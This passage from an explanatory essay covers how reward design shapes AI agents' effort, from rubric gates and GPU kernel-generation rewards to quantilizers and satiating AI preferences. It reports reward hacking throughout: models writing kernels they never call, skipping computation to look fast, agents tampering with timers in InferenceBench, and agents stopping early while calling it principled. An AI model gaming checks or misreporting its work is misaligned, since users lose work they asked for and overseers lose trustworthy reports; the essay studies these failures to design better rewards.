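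When the model imitated high-scoring answers from the same rubric collection, appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the training data didn't cause the problem. Using a rubric to choose good answers seems much safer than letting a model search for whatever scores well on it.

The harm also depends on the subject. On smaller sets of questions, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't yet explain why writing improved.

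### Sums, products, minimums and gates

To compare these rewards, suppose a judge scores answers to the fever question from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the referral is right, and whether the answer covers fluids, comfort and taking a temperature. The padded answer covers everything well except the referral, the focused one gets the referral right and covers the rest briefly, and the bare one gives only the referral. The gated reward, in the last column, is the average of the four scores if the referral scores at least 0.5, and zero otherwise.

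| Answer | Referral | Other three | Average | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.2 | 1 each | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Focused | 1 | 0.5 each | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Bare | 1 | 0 each | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average ranks answers in the same order as a sum would, and it puts the padded answer first. The product does too, because three half marks multiply to an eighth. The minimum puts the focused answer first but gives the bare answer zero, although a parent would be better off with a correct referral and no other advice than with the padded answer. Only the gate ranks the padded answer last, and to use it the designer must know in advance which criterion is essential.

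The rewards also differ in how much they increase for a small improvement. If the padded answer's referral score rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the average rises by 0.025 and the product and minimum by 0.1. The gated reward stays at 0 until the score reaches 0.5, then jumps to 0.88. The gate is therefore another bar, and an agent that can't clear it has no reason to improve.

When the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the product and the minimum both equal 1 if every criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The medical study used this rule within each group. Merging all the criteria into one group left appropriateness just as high, at 36.9, but lowered coverage to 33.5. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers compared during training, every answer got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. The study didn't test the product or minimum of graded scores.

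Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model on questions about images. They divided the criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer earned nothing if it failed one essential criterion or only partly met two, and otherwise earned a weighted sum. The method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on checkable final answers alone, depending on the training data. It also rescaled the scores and changed how the judge checked each criterion, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gate.

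A gate applies one condition to the whole answer, but criteria often depend on each other in more specific ways. For example, advice on a medicine's dose is worth little if the medicine is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies among criteria and uses it to adjust each score before adding them up. This is more precise than grouping, but it requires working out the dependencies for every question.

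Even a plain average may not weight the criteria as its designer intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence depends on how sharply the judge separates answers that meet it from answers that don't. If a judge typically gives 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the reward, even though both have the same official weight.

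Rescaling the criteria so that each has the same influence made the rankings worse. In one test, the share of answer sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling magnified the noise in the judge's less certain scores. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping how far any single criterion could separate two answers. Without a correction like this, a criterion that the judge finds hard to assess will tend to affect the reward less than its weight suggests, which gives agents one more reason to skip work that is hard to check.

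## Do bottleneck-aware rewards fix it?

A bottleneck-aware reward gives extra credit for work on the part of a task that limits the overall result. In the shop, that part is the duplicate search. Removing it would make the program 12.5 times as fast, while even an instant date function would save only one minute.

Liu and colleagues tried such a reward on models that write code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, to fix the lazy optimization that had appeared in their own training. The reward helped in their experiments, but the improvement was much smaller when another group reran the method. The formula can also score slower programs above faster ones.

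### Kernels, fusion and KernelBench

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one step of a calculation on many numbers at once. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a Python library that calls a ready-made kernel for each operation. Some of these kernels come from the chipmaker Nvidia and are very hard to beat, especially those for matrix multiplication and convolution, the main operation in many image models.

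Running a separate kernel for each operation can waste time, because each kernel writes its result to the GPU's main memory and the next one has to read it back. *KernelZero* (2026) explains that fusion merges a chain of operations into a single kernel, so the intermediate results stay in small, fast memory on the chip. For example, a fused kernel can multiply two matrices, add a constant and replace negative numbers with zero before it writes anything to main memory. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that this saves time only if the bottleneck is moving data rather than arithmetic.

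The standard test is KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs for a model to speed up. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations that fusion can speed up, and Level 3 has 50 complete AI models. Fast@1 is the share of attempts that give the right output and run at least as fast as the original program. Fast@1.2 is the same measure with a minimum speed of 1.2 times the original's.

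### Hacked kernels and lazy ones

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPUs. The reward was 1 if the program contained valid Triton code and passed the tests, and 0 otherwise, so speed didn't count. Reinforcement learning changed the results on KernelBench as follows:

| | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | More than twice as fast |
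|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 29% → 36% | 10% → 10% | 4% → 6% |
| Level 2 | 27% → 45% | 8% → 17% | 3% → 0% |
| Level 3 | 6% → 20% | 2% → 10% | 2% → 4% |

Correctness improved everywhere, while large speedups stayed rare. The drop to zero on Level 2 involves only three problems, so it could be chance.

When the task was a convolution followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the model often wrote a kernel for the ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch. It also sometimes wrote a kernel that it never called. Writing only the ReLU kernel is lazy but valid, while writing an uncalled kernel is reward hacking, because the program would fail a check that it runs its own kernel. When *TritonRL* (2025) retested AutoTriton on one set of problems, 57% of its programs were correct under stricter validity checks, compared with 87% without them.

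Liu and colleagues found both kinds of kernel in their own training. In one program, the model wrote a kernel for LayerNorm, an operation that rescales numbers inside an AI model, but never ran it. The program also skipped the real computation in PyTorch's training mode, which made it look fast. To catch this, the researchers record which kernels run and mark a program as incorrect if it runs none of its own. The share of hacked programs on Level 2 then fell from about 20% to about 3% during training. Training without this check stalled after about 50 steps.

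That check couldn't catch the lazy kernel, because the kernel ran and gave the right answer. It replaced a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. A profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, showed that the kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. In a better solution that fused most of the operations, the model's own kernels accounted for 86.15%.

### A graded reward that stalled

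The researchers first trained their models on 8,000 examples from GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning. The model had three turns at each problem, and after each turn it received any error messages, the measured speed and the profiler's results. The reward for a turn was

*R* = *C* × (1 + speedup)

where *C* is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The speedup is the original program's running time divided by the new one's, up to a maximum of 3.

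This reward was already graded, yet Fast@1.2 stalled after about 100 training steps while Fast@1 kept rising. The models were learning to write more kernels that were correct but made little difference to speed.

Risk may explain part of this. A lazy kernel with a speedup of 1.0 earns 2.00, while a fused kernel with a speedup of 1.5 (an invented figure) would earn 2.50. If the lazy kernel always works and a failed fusion earns nothing, fusion has to succeed more than 80% of the time to earn more on average. A small model is unlikely to be that reliable, so the lazy kernel probably earns more even though the reward increases with speed.

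Liu and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was unstable training. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can destabilise training. The researchers discarded any attempt where the two sets of probabilities differed by more than 0.1% on average, or where they differed drastically on a single token. Training became much steadier, but Fast@1.2 still levelled off. They concluded that instability was a real problem but hadn't caused the ceiling.

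Their other explanation was that the reward itself didn't distinguish well enough between trivial changes and ones that dealt with the bottleneck.

### Rewarding the part that takes the time

To address this, the researchers added a term called the profiling ratio:

PR = *T*_generated / *T*_total

Here *T*_generated is the GPU time spent in kernels the model wrote, and *T*_total is the new program's total GPU time. The reward becomes

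*R* = *C* × (1 + speedup + PR)

With the profiler's figures for the two kernels, and the same invented speedup for the fused one, the rewards are:

| Kernel | Speedup | PR | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 1.0 | 0.00014 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fused | 1.5 | 0.8615 | 2.50 | 3.36 |

The gap grows from 0.50 to 1.36. The fused kernel now has to succeed only about 60% of the time to earn more on average than a lazy one that always works.

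Lazy attempts could still swamp training if there were enough of them, so the researchers also filtered the attempts. They kept each one with probability

clip((PR − 0.3) / 0.1, 0, 1)

where "clip" means that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. An attempt with a PR of 0.3 or less is always discarded, one at 0.35 has an even chance, and one at 0.4 or more is always kept. A sharp cutoff at 0.3 worked less well than this gradual one, but better than using neither PR nor the filter.

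### Can slow code earn more?

Since PR is a share of running time, a model can raise it by making its own kernels slower. Liu and colleagues argue that this won't pay, because PR can't exceed 1 and the speedup term outweighs it. To check this, let *T*_other be the time spent in code the model left alone, and measure everything on the same clock. For a correct program below the speedup cap, the reward is

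*R* = 1 + (*T*_reference + *T*_generated) / (*T*_other + *T*_generated)

where *T*_reference is the original program's running time. As *T*_generated grows, the reward changes at the rate

(*T*_other − *T*_reference) / (*T*_other + *T*_generated)²

Slowing a kernel therefore lowers the reward unless the untouched part alone takes longer than the whole original program. That would be unusual, but it could happen if the rewrite made PyTorch do a lot of extra copying.

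Above the cap, this protection disappears. Suppose the original program took 100 milliseconds, and the new one spends 10 in PyTorch and 10 in the model's own kernels. The new program is five times as fast, but the speedup counts as only 3, so the reward is 4.50. If the model slows its kernels to 23 milliseconds, the program is only about three times as fast as the original, yet the reward rises to 4.70. Speedups this large were rare for these models, but a more capable model could reach the cap often.

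The protection is also weak for lazy kernels, because their *T*_other is almost equal to *T*_reference. A model could slow a lazy kernel until it took 40% of the GPU time. The speedup would fall to about 0.6 and PR would rise to 0.4, so the reward would stay close to 2.00. The filter would then keep an attempt that it would otherwise discard. The rise in Fast@1.2 suggests that the models in the study didn't generally learn to do this.

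#### When the library is better

A bigger problem arises when the model replaces good code with its own slower version. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds, 75 of them in Nvidia's convolution and 25 in simpler operations. The formula gives these rewards:

| What the model does | New time | Speedup | PR | Reward | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the convolution, fuses the rest | 80 ms | 1.25 | 0.06 | 2.31 | always discards |
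| Rewrites everything, no faster | 100 ms | 1.0 | 1 | 3.00 | always keeps |
| Rewrites everything, half as fast | 200 ms | 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | always keeps |

The only improvement earns the lowest reward. PR treats leaving the convolution alone as neglect, even though Nvidia's version may be the best available.

This pressure may have affected training. Liu and colleagues' model tried to write its own convolutions but couldn't match Nvidia's library, and it then concentrated on fusing the other operations. In *daVinci-kernel*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same reward and had them collect tips from their most successful attempts. One tip was to leave convolution and matrix multiplication to the library and fuse only the simple operations that follow.

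PR can also be low when an optimization succeeds, because it measures the program after the change. The rebuilt duplicate search takes two of the shop program's remaining ten minutes, which gives a PR of 0.2. The speedup would still earn it a much higher overall reward than the date function, but the filter would discard it. A better measure would be the share of the *original* running time spent in the replaced code, which is 92% for the duplicate search and 1% for the date function. An agent couldn't raise that share by writing slow code. It could still make a pointless edit to the slow function, so the bonus should apply only if the program gets faster.

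### How much did it help?

With the full method, the 8-billion-parameter model's Fast@1.2 on Level 2 rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%, close to the 26.7% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model. These results can't be attributed to PR alone, because the same training also included the speed reward, the check for hacked kernels, the stabilising measures and the filter.

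The researchers' comparison of training runs isolates the effect of PR better. Stabilising the training didn't raise the maximum Fast@1.2, but adding PR and the filter raised it substantially. They also made training more stable, which may explain part of the gain.

Large speedups remained uncommon. On Level 2, 7.4% of the larger model's attempts ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the original, and 2.1% ran at least twice as fast. On Level 3, only 1.2% ran at least 1.2 times as fast.

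The results were weaker still against torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that fuses operations automatically. On Level 2, the larger model's code was at least as fast as torch.compile's in 23.5% of attempts, but at least 1.2 times as fast in only 1.9%. Much of what the model learned was probably fusion that a programmer could already get by turning on torch.compile.

Even after this training, the model's first version often wasn't its best. In one LayerNorm task, it reached a speedup of 1.04 on the first turn, 1.21 on the second and 1.45 on the third. When the researchers gave it more turns on Level 2 and counted its best version of each program, Fast@1.2 rose to 47.8%. The model could therefore have closed some of the earlier shortfall, although choosing the best of several versions also lets it benefit from luck.

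#### A less encouraging rerun

Fu and colleagues repeated the training as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the Level 2 results before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, original study | 8.8% → 46.0% | 5.6% → 20.0% |
| 8B model, rerun | 11.8% → 26.8% | 8.6% → 9.4% |
| 14B model, rerun | 20.9% → 58.5% | 12.4% → 18.1% |

In the rerun of the 8B model, Fast@1 more than doubled while Fast@1.2 barely changed, which is the pattern PR was meant to fix. The 14B model did better, but its Fast@1.2 score levelled off during training and then gradually declined.

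Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so the rerun may understate what PR can do. Fu and colleagues' own models, trained with the same reward and the collected tips, reached 22.1% and 27.1% on Fast@1.2. Versions trained without tips reached 16.5% and 22.0%. The 8B model's score therefore ranged from 9.4% to 22.1% under the same reward formula, which suggests that the starting data and the rest of the training matter at least as much as PR.

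One of their examples also shows the limits of optimizing the slowest step. A program ran a convolution and several other operations, but its final steps always turned the result into zeros. Liu and colleagues' method produced a version that still ran the convolution and was 1.07 times as fast as the original. Given a tip about checking for constants, Fu and colleagues' model skipped the calculation, filled the output with zeros and doubled the speed. The profiler could show that the convolution was the slowest step, but not that the program didn't need it.

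### Other ways to discourage lazy kernels

Another approach is to set the pass mark where a trivial change can't reach it. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, gave their agent a reward of −1 for an incorrect program and 1 for a correct one. The reward rose to 2 if the program was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it was also more than 5% faster than torch.compile. They compared this with a reward equal to the measured speedup over torch.compile:

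| Reward | Programs faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speedup | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Steps | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The steps did far better, which counts against the idea that graded rewards lead agents to do more work. Dai and colleagues explain that measured speedups contain outliers and favour kernels that are easy to speed up, so a larger speedup doesn't reliably mean better work.

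The agent also went far past the last bar. Its instructions allowed it to stop at 5% faster than torch.compile, and extra speed earned nothing more. This fits the one-bar model if the agent faced little or no penalty for extra effort and couldn't be sure how fast its program would be. However, the reported speedups come from the fastest version in each run, so they don't show where the agent would have chosen to stop.

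The shape of a graded reward matters. *DRTriton* (2026) trained a small model with several versions of a speed reward. When the reward was proportional to the speedup, 3.1% of the model's Level 1 programs beat PyTorch, compared with 18.6% when it grew with the logarithm of the speedup. A logarithm gives the same credit for going from 1× to 2× as for going from 2× to 4×, so a few very large speedups have less influence.

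*AMDKernelVault* (2026) squares the logarithm of the speedup. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, a program with no speedup earns nothing from this part of the reward, and a 1.5× speedup earns about five times as much as a 1.2× one. *Less is more* (2026), which trains a model to choose what to measure with a profiler, also gives zero reward unless the new program is faster than the original.

Other recent work still gives most of the reward for correctness. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), a correct kernel with no speedup earns at least 0.90 out of a possible 1.30, and speedups beyond 2× earn nothing extra. Credit for correctness helps a model that can barely write a working kernel, but once the model does that reliably, the same credit makes lazy kernels a safe choice.

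A developer could also ban the shortcut. *MusaCoder* (2026) gives no positive reward to programs that fall back on forbidden PyTorch operations, and Dai and colleagues block some fallbacks too. Such a rule would catch the model that wrote only the ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch. But it could rule out the best solution when the library's convolution is better than anything the model can write.

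#### Fast compared with what?

A reward for speed depends on the program used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that KernelBench normally runs PyTorch with a fast mode for matrix arithmetic switched off. A model could appear to make a large improvement by switching that mode on and calling the same Nvidia library that PyTorch uses. When the researchers switched it on for the original programs and added hidden tests, the average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88. This means the kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, although the model had found a correct kernel for at least 96% of the problems at every level.

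This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was saving effort, because it wrote each program in one go, without a chance to time it and try again, and correct kernels are much easier to write than fast ones. But a training reward based on the slower comparison would have given the model credit for an improvement that users could get by changing a setting.

Stricter checks matter for large speedups too. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on measured speed and at first saw an overall speedup of 18×, but 82 of the 250 programs were doing work that the timer didn't measure. After the researchers fixed this, the average was 3.12× and the median 1.42×, so a few very large gains accounted for much of the average. Dai and colleagues point out that the model trained on the same problems it was tested on.

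### What could do the profiler's job elsewhere?

The simplest option is to show the agent a profile instead of building one into its reward. PyTorch's *KernelAgent Hardware Guided GPU Kernel Optimization via Multi Agent Orchestration* describes a system that uses profiling data to diagnose the bottleneck and choose a remedy. Dai and colleagues likewise instruct their agent to profile the original program before writing anything. The shop's owner could also ask her agent to find out where the 100 minutes go and start with the largest item. The agent wouldn't need any new training, but it might still ignore what it finds.

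For goals other than speed, a developer needs a different total that can be divided among its causes. For a program that keeps crashing, this could be the number of crashes from each fault, so that fixing the cause of half the crashes earns more than fixing a fault that users rarely encounter. For a company's computing bill, it could be the cost of each service. The developer has to measure these totals again after every change, because the bottleneck moves. Once the shop's duplicate search is down to two minutes, the seven minutes of miscellaneous work become the largest item.

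Tests are harder to divide up this way, but a developer can plant faults in a program and count how many the tests catch. The ten trivial tests that Gemini wrote in the *MONA* experiment would probably have caught very few. A reward based on planted faults would favour tests that cover the parts where mistakes are likely, provided the faults are realistic and hidden from the agent.

Measuring which stretch of work made a difference may help on long tasks. Zhou and colleagues divide a run into segments and score the code at the end of each one. Half of a segment's reward depends on the final result, and the other half on how much the score changed during that segment. An agent therefore earns less for a segment of changes that don't raise the score than for one in which it fixes a serious error. Unlike a profiler, this method can't show the agent in advance where to work, and it needs a score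 that someone can recalculate during the run.

Research rarely has such a score, but numerical estimates come close. Suppose an agent estimating the market for a product knows the number of possible customers to within 5%, but the share who would buy could be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Varying each figure across its plausible range shows that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the share, so another day spent refining the number of customers would barely improve the estimate. A reward could give more credit for narrowing the figure that matters most, but it would also have to check the new range, since an agent could simply claim to be more certain.

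For most other research, someone has to judge which weakness matters most. For example, if a reviewer decides that a paper's conclusion rests on one small experiment, the reward could give most of its credit for repeating that experiment properly. The reviewer's judgment is much less reliable than a profiler's timings. A persuasive write-up can also sway the reviewer, so the reward would have to depend on the new experiment itself, and the agent shouldn't brief the reviewer.

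## When is good enough the right place to stop?

Once the shop's agent has rebuilt the duplicate search, the nightly program takes ten minutes, seven of which go to miscellaneous work. The agent should stop there, because the program runs while the shop is closed and nobody would notice if it took five minutes instead of ten. Speeding up the miscellaneous work would mean changing code in a dozen places. The owner would have to pay for the work and then either read every change or trust that none of them had broken the report.

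Extra work can also go beyond what someone asked for. A user who wants one bug fixed may not want the surrounding code rewritten, even if the new code is better. Extra work can waste money too, as when coding agents keep testing a repair that already works.

An agent that keeps changing finished work may also ruin it. AutoLab would still count the best earlier version, but a user gets the final version.

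### What an unlimited score can do

The agents in *InferenceBench* (2026) worked under that harsher rule. Each had two hours and one graphics processor to set up a server that answered requests to a language model as fast as possible. The score was the final server's speed relative to a simple PyTorch version, with no upper limit. The server also had to keep at least 95% of the original's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, and a second AI model inspected each run for cheating. A run that failed either check scored 1, the same as the simple version.

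The inspector flagged 11 of the 180 runs (6.1%). In the most extreme one, the server appeared to produce 118 million tokens per second, which is impossible on that hardware. The agent had interfered with the speed measurement instead of making the model faster. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a bar of 121.6. In two other runs, the agents made the clock stop before the real work had begun.

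The researchers didn't try a capped score, so these runs don't show that the missing limit caused the cheating, but arithmetic shows how a cap would change the incentive. The extreme run's claimed speed per token was about 6.4 million times the simple server's, while the best agent averaged 12 times on that task. Suppose an agent can honestly score 12, and scores 1 if the inspector catches it cheating. With no cap, cheating gives a higher average score unless the inspector catches more than 99.9998% of cheats. With a cap of 15, the inspector only has to catch more than about 21% to make honest work score higher. The cap does little to deter an agent that can't achieve any honest speedup, because it would score 1 whether it worked honestly or was caught cheating.

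Extra time didn't improve the average score either. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.37 across the four tasks with two hours and 3.24 with eight, a drop well within the noise. The researchers attribute the decline partly to more failed and invalid runs at longer time budgets, including some that the inspector flagged for reward hacking.

Some agents also lost good work by carrying on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89 for the servers it left running at the end, but would have scored 7.77 for the best ones it had measured earlier. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 2.25 to 8.61 with a stricter prompt, which required the agent to change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking.

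Yet many agents settled for too little. The prompt told them to keep improving until time ran out, and software restarted any agent that quit early. Even so, in 58.3% of runs the agent tried at most one set of non-default options before submitting a working server. An automatic search through the same kind of options, with the same two hours, scored 11.53, while the best agent scored 8.08. A score with no upper limit therefore didn't keep agents from settling early, and it increased the possible gain for agents that cheated.

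### The bar the asker would endorse

The shop's program passes its tests whether it takes 99.5 minutes or ten, so the tests can't show where the agent should stop. A better question is whether the person asking would endorse stopping there if she knew how much work going further would take and what it would bring. The owner wouldn't endorse stopping at 99.5 minutes, because a standard fix would save another ninety, but she would at ten.

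This resembles the stopping rule that Zheng and colleagues tested, except that it counts value to a person instead of benchmark points. For more work to be worthwhile, that value must outweigh the money, delay and review time it requires, as well as the risk to finished work. An agent that follows this rule is satisficing much as Simon described, but on someone else's behalf.

#### A quick script

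Suppose someone wants to rename 300 holiday photos by date, once. A ten-line script will do it, and the agent should stop there. If it added settings, error messages and a test suite, the user would have 400 lines to read and would never run most of them.

Even so, the user would want the script to check whether two photos have the same date and time, because a carelessly written script may overwrite one with the other. The check takes a few lines, and an overwritten photo may be impossible to recover. A user can therefore endorse a low standard for most qualities of a piece of work and still want a high standard for one of them.

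#### A security audit

Suppose an agent is asked to "audit the site and report any vulnerabilities" for a web shop that accepts input from strangers in 40 places. The agent checks 12, finds three real flaws, and writes a clear report. The report arguably complies with the request, but an attacker needs only one flaw, and the three the agent found reveal little about the other 28 places.

If checking another place costs $20 and has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would cost the shop $50,000, the check is worth $1,000 on average, so the agent should carry on. It could reasonably skip a page where the chance is one in 10,000, since that check is worth only $5. If the budget runs out after 12 places, the owner might still endorse stopping, provided the agent started with the places that handle payments and passwords and its report lists any places it didn't check.

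#### A literature review

How thorough a literature review should be depends on what the reader will use it for. A few good sources are enough for a school talk, but someone writing a treatment guideline needs to know about even a single trial that contradicts the rest, because that trial could change the advice.

An agent searching the literature can reasonably stop when new searches no longer find anything that could change the conclusion. The searches have to differ from one another, though, since rewording the same query mostly returns the same papers. If searches with different terms and the reference lists of the main papers turn up only studies the agent has already read, another search is unlikely to add much.

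#### Who decides?

The weakness of this criterion is that the agent usually applies it, and the agent may be biased, as Opus 4.8 seemed to be when it called early stopping a principled limitation. An agent could also sincerely misjudge what a user would want.

If the agent tells the user what it left undone, she can apply the criterion herself, which reduces both problems. When a fix would help a lot, takes little work and is easy to undo, the agent should usually just make it.

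### Quantilizers

Some safety researchers want AI systems to satisfice, or settle for a good enough plan, because a written goal always leaves something out and the plan that scores highest may be one that nobody wanted. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that avoids searching for the best plan.

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well they should serve the stated goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

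This limits how much harm the agent can do on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the key step. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most *D*(*a*) / *q*. Multiplying by any cost that is never negative, and adding up over all the actions, gives

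expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1 / *q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The bound holds even for harms the designer never thought of.

Suppose 1,000 human programmers tried to speed up the shop's program. Of these, 899 would save a minute or less, 100 would rebuild the duplicate search, and one would make the program print stored reports, which takes no time. An agent that maximizes speed would make the program print stored reports. A 0.1-quantilizer would pick at random from the fastest 100 attempts, of which 99 are rebuilds and one is the cheat. It would do good work 99% of the time and cheat 1% of the time, ten times as often as the programmers.

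So a quantilizer can be a demanding satisficer. Its threshold is relative to what people would do, and the date function wouldn't meet it. But this depends on ranking the attempts by speed. If all 1,000 passed the tests and the agent ranked them by test results alone, they would tie, and picking at random would give the owner a trivial change about 90% of the time.

Taylor's design also addresses the objection that a simpler satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that is an effective way to meet a target. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely would. However, MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Picking from the top half of the options can double an action's probability, so over 20 steps a particular harmful sequence could become about a million times (2²⁰) as likely as it was in the base distribution.

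Choosing among complete runs avoids that multiplication. If a model makes ten attempts and a grader keeps the best one, no outcome is more than ten times as likely as in a single attempt. Training a model to quantilize on its own is harder. Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem in reply to a reader.

The experimental evidence is modest. Carey compared quantilizers with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the ordinary agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary agents on the true goal in all three tasks. But plain imitation of people did somewhat better still in two of the tasks, and in the third only the strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation.

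### Giving an AI what it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying the AI instead of limiting its search. An AI may have picked up an unintended preference, such as one for high scores. If that preference takes little to satisfy, developers could satisfy it in full as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

Developers first find out what would satisfy the AI by offering it a choice between a guaranteed outcome, such as a high reward or a payment, and a 99% chance of whichever easily provided outcome it most prefers. They adjust the guaranteed outcome until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then provide it on every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The AI then has little to gain by cheating and could lose a lot if someone catches it.

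Redwood Research compares an AI's drive for high scores to hunger. Almost anyone hungry enough would lie or steal to eat, but people who have eaten can attend to other things. An AI that no longer needs to chase scores might put more of its effort into helping, especially on research that nobody can check well. But it must already want to help. If it had some other ambition, satisfying its drive for scores could free it to pursue that instead.

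The proposal comes with a warning that satiated AIs might "try less hard". A wish for reward may keep an agent working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Without that wish, a habit of efficiency could lead the agent to stop early.

The one-bar model shows how sensitive effort could be to the reward for passing. Suppose the agent gets 0.99 whatever it does and another 0.01 for passing. Passing still takes 25 units of effort, so it is worthwhile only if each unit subtracts less than 0.0004 from the agent's payoff. The limit was 0.04 when passing earned the whole reward. If effort subtracts nothing, even a tiny bonus is enough, which fits Redwood's point that a pure reward seeker should in theory try as hard as ever.

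Redwood Research thinks a little extra training might restore the lost effort. The risk is that the AI would get used to the payment, as people do to a higher income, and no longer find it satisfying. The essay reports no measurements of effort. When its author offered Claude Opus 4.6 charitable donations for answering a history question, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

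Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a related approach, training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it could prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. However much it had, it would still want a little more, so it might still have some reason to earn a bonus.

### A reward with a ceiling

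Capping a reward should reduce an agent's incentive to exploit it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this on small agents in a grid world. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, which decreased the longer the agent took.

The agents also had three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly until the agent did something to relieve it. The total drive *D* was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the amount by which *D* had fallen. Over an episode of *T* steps, these rewards add up to

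(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ, with *t* = *T* at the end

Since *D* can't be negative, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

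The ceiling should have prevented this. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. One that resets its needs at the start, walks to the goal and perhaps resets them again just before arriving earns at least about 1.46. Metoyer checked 200 layouts for each task and found that solving the task always earned more. The best policy uses the reset once or twice and still solves the task.

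Most of the agents had never learned the task, so they hadn't exactly decided to abandon it. Their choices stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. In replays they still collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from their needs. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that almost any behaviour kept the needs low once the reset was available, and that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

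A penalty of 0.1 for each reset fixed the problem in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs solved the task. So a ceiling removes a perfect optimizer's reason to neglect the task, but a real learner may neglect it anyway. Metoyer used tiny networks and one training algorithm, and none of the results apply directly to language models.

The result doesn't directly test Redwood's proposal either, because Metoyer's agents could satisfy themselves while they were still learning, whereas Redwood would mainly satisfy an AI that has already learned to work. But it does suggest that an agent shouldn't be able to satisfy itself, and that developers should be careful about satisfying it during training.

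### Content with its reward, but working for the user

An agent might be satisfied with its own reward and still work hard for the person asking, as people sometimes do. In a comment on *when to use quantilization*, a reader imagines paying teachers a bonus if their pupils' test scores reach a moderate threshold. Good teachers can expect to reach it without teaching to the test, so they are free to teach well. If the bonus kept rising with the scores, they would be under pressure to teach to the test. The argument assumes that good teachers care about their pupils' learning.

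An AI would need a similar motive. In the effort model, suppose a satiated agent gains nothing further from reward but gives some weight *w* to the quality of the user's result. It then does best to maximize

*w*√*e* / 10 − λ*e*

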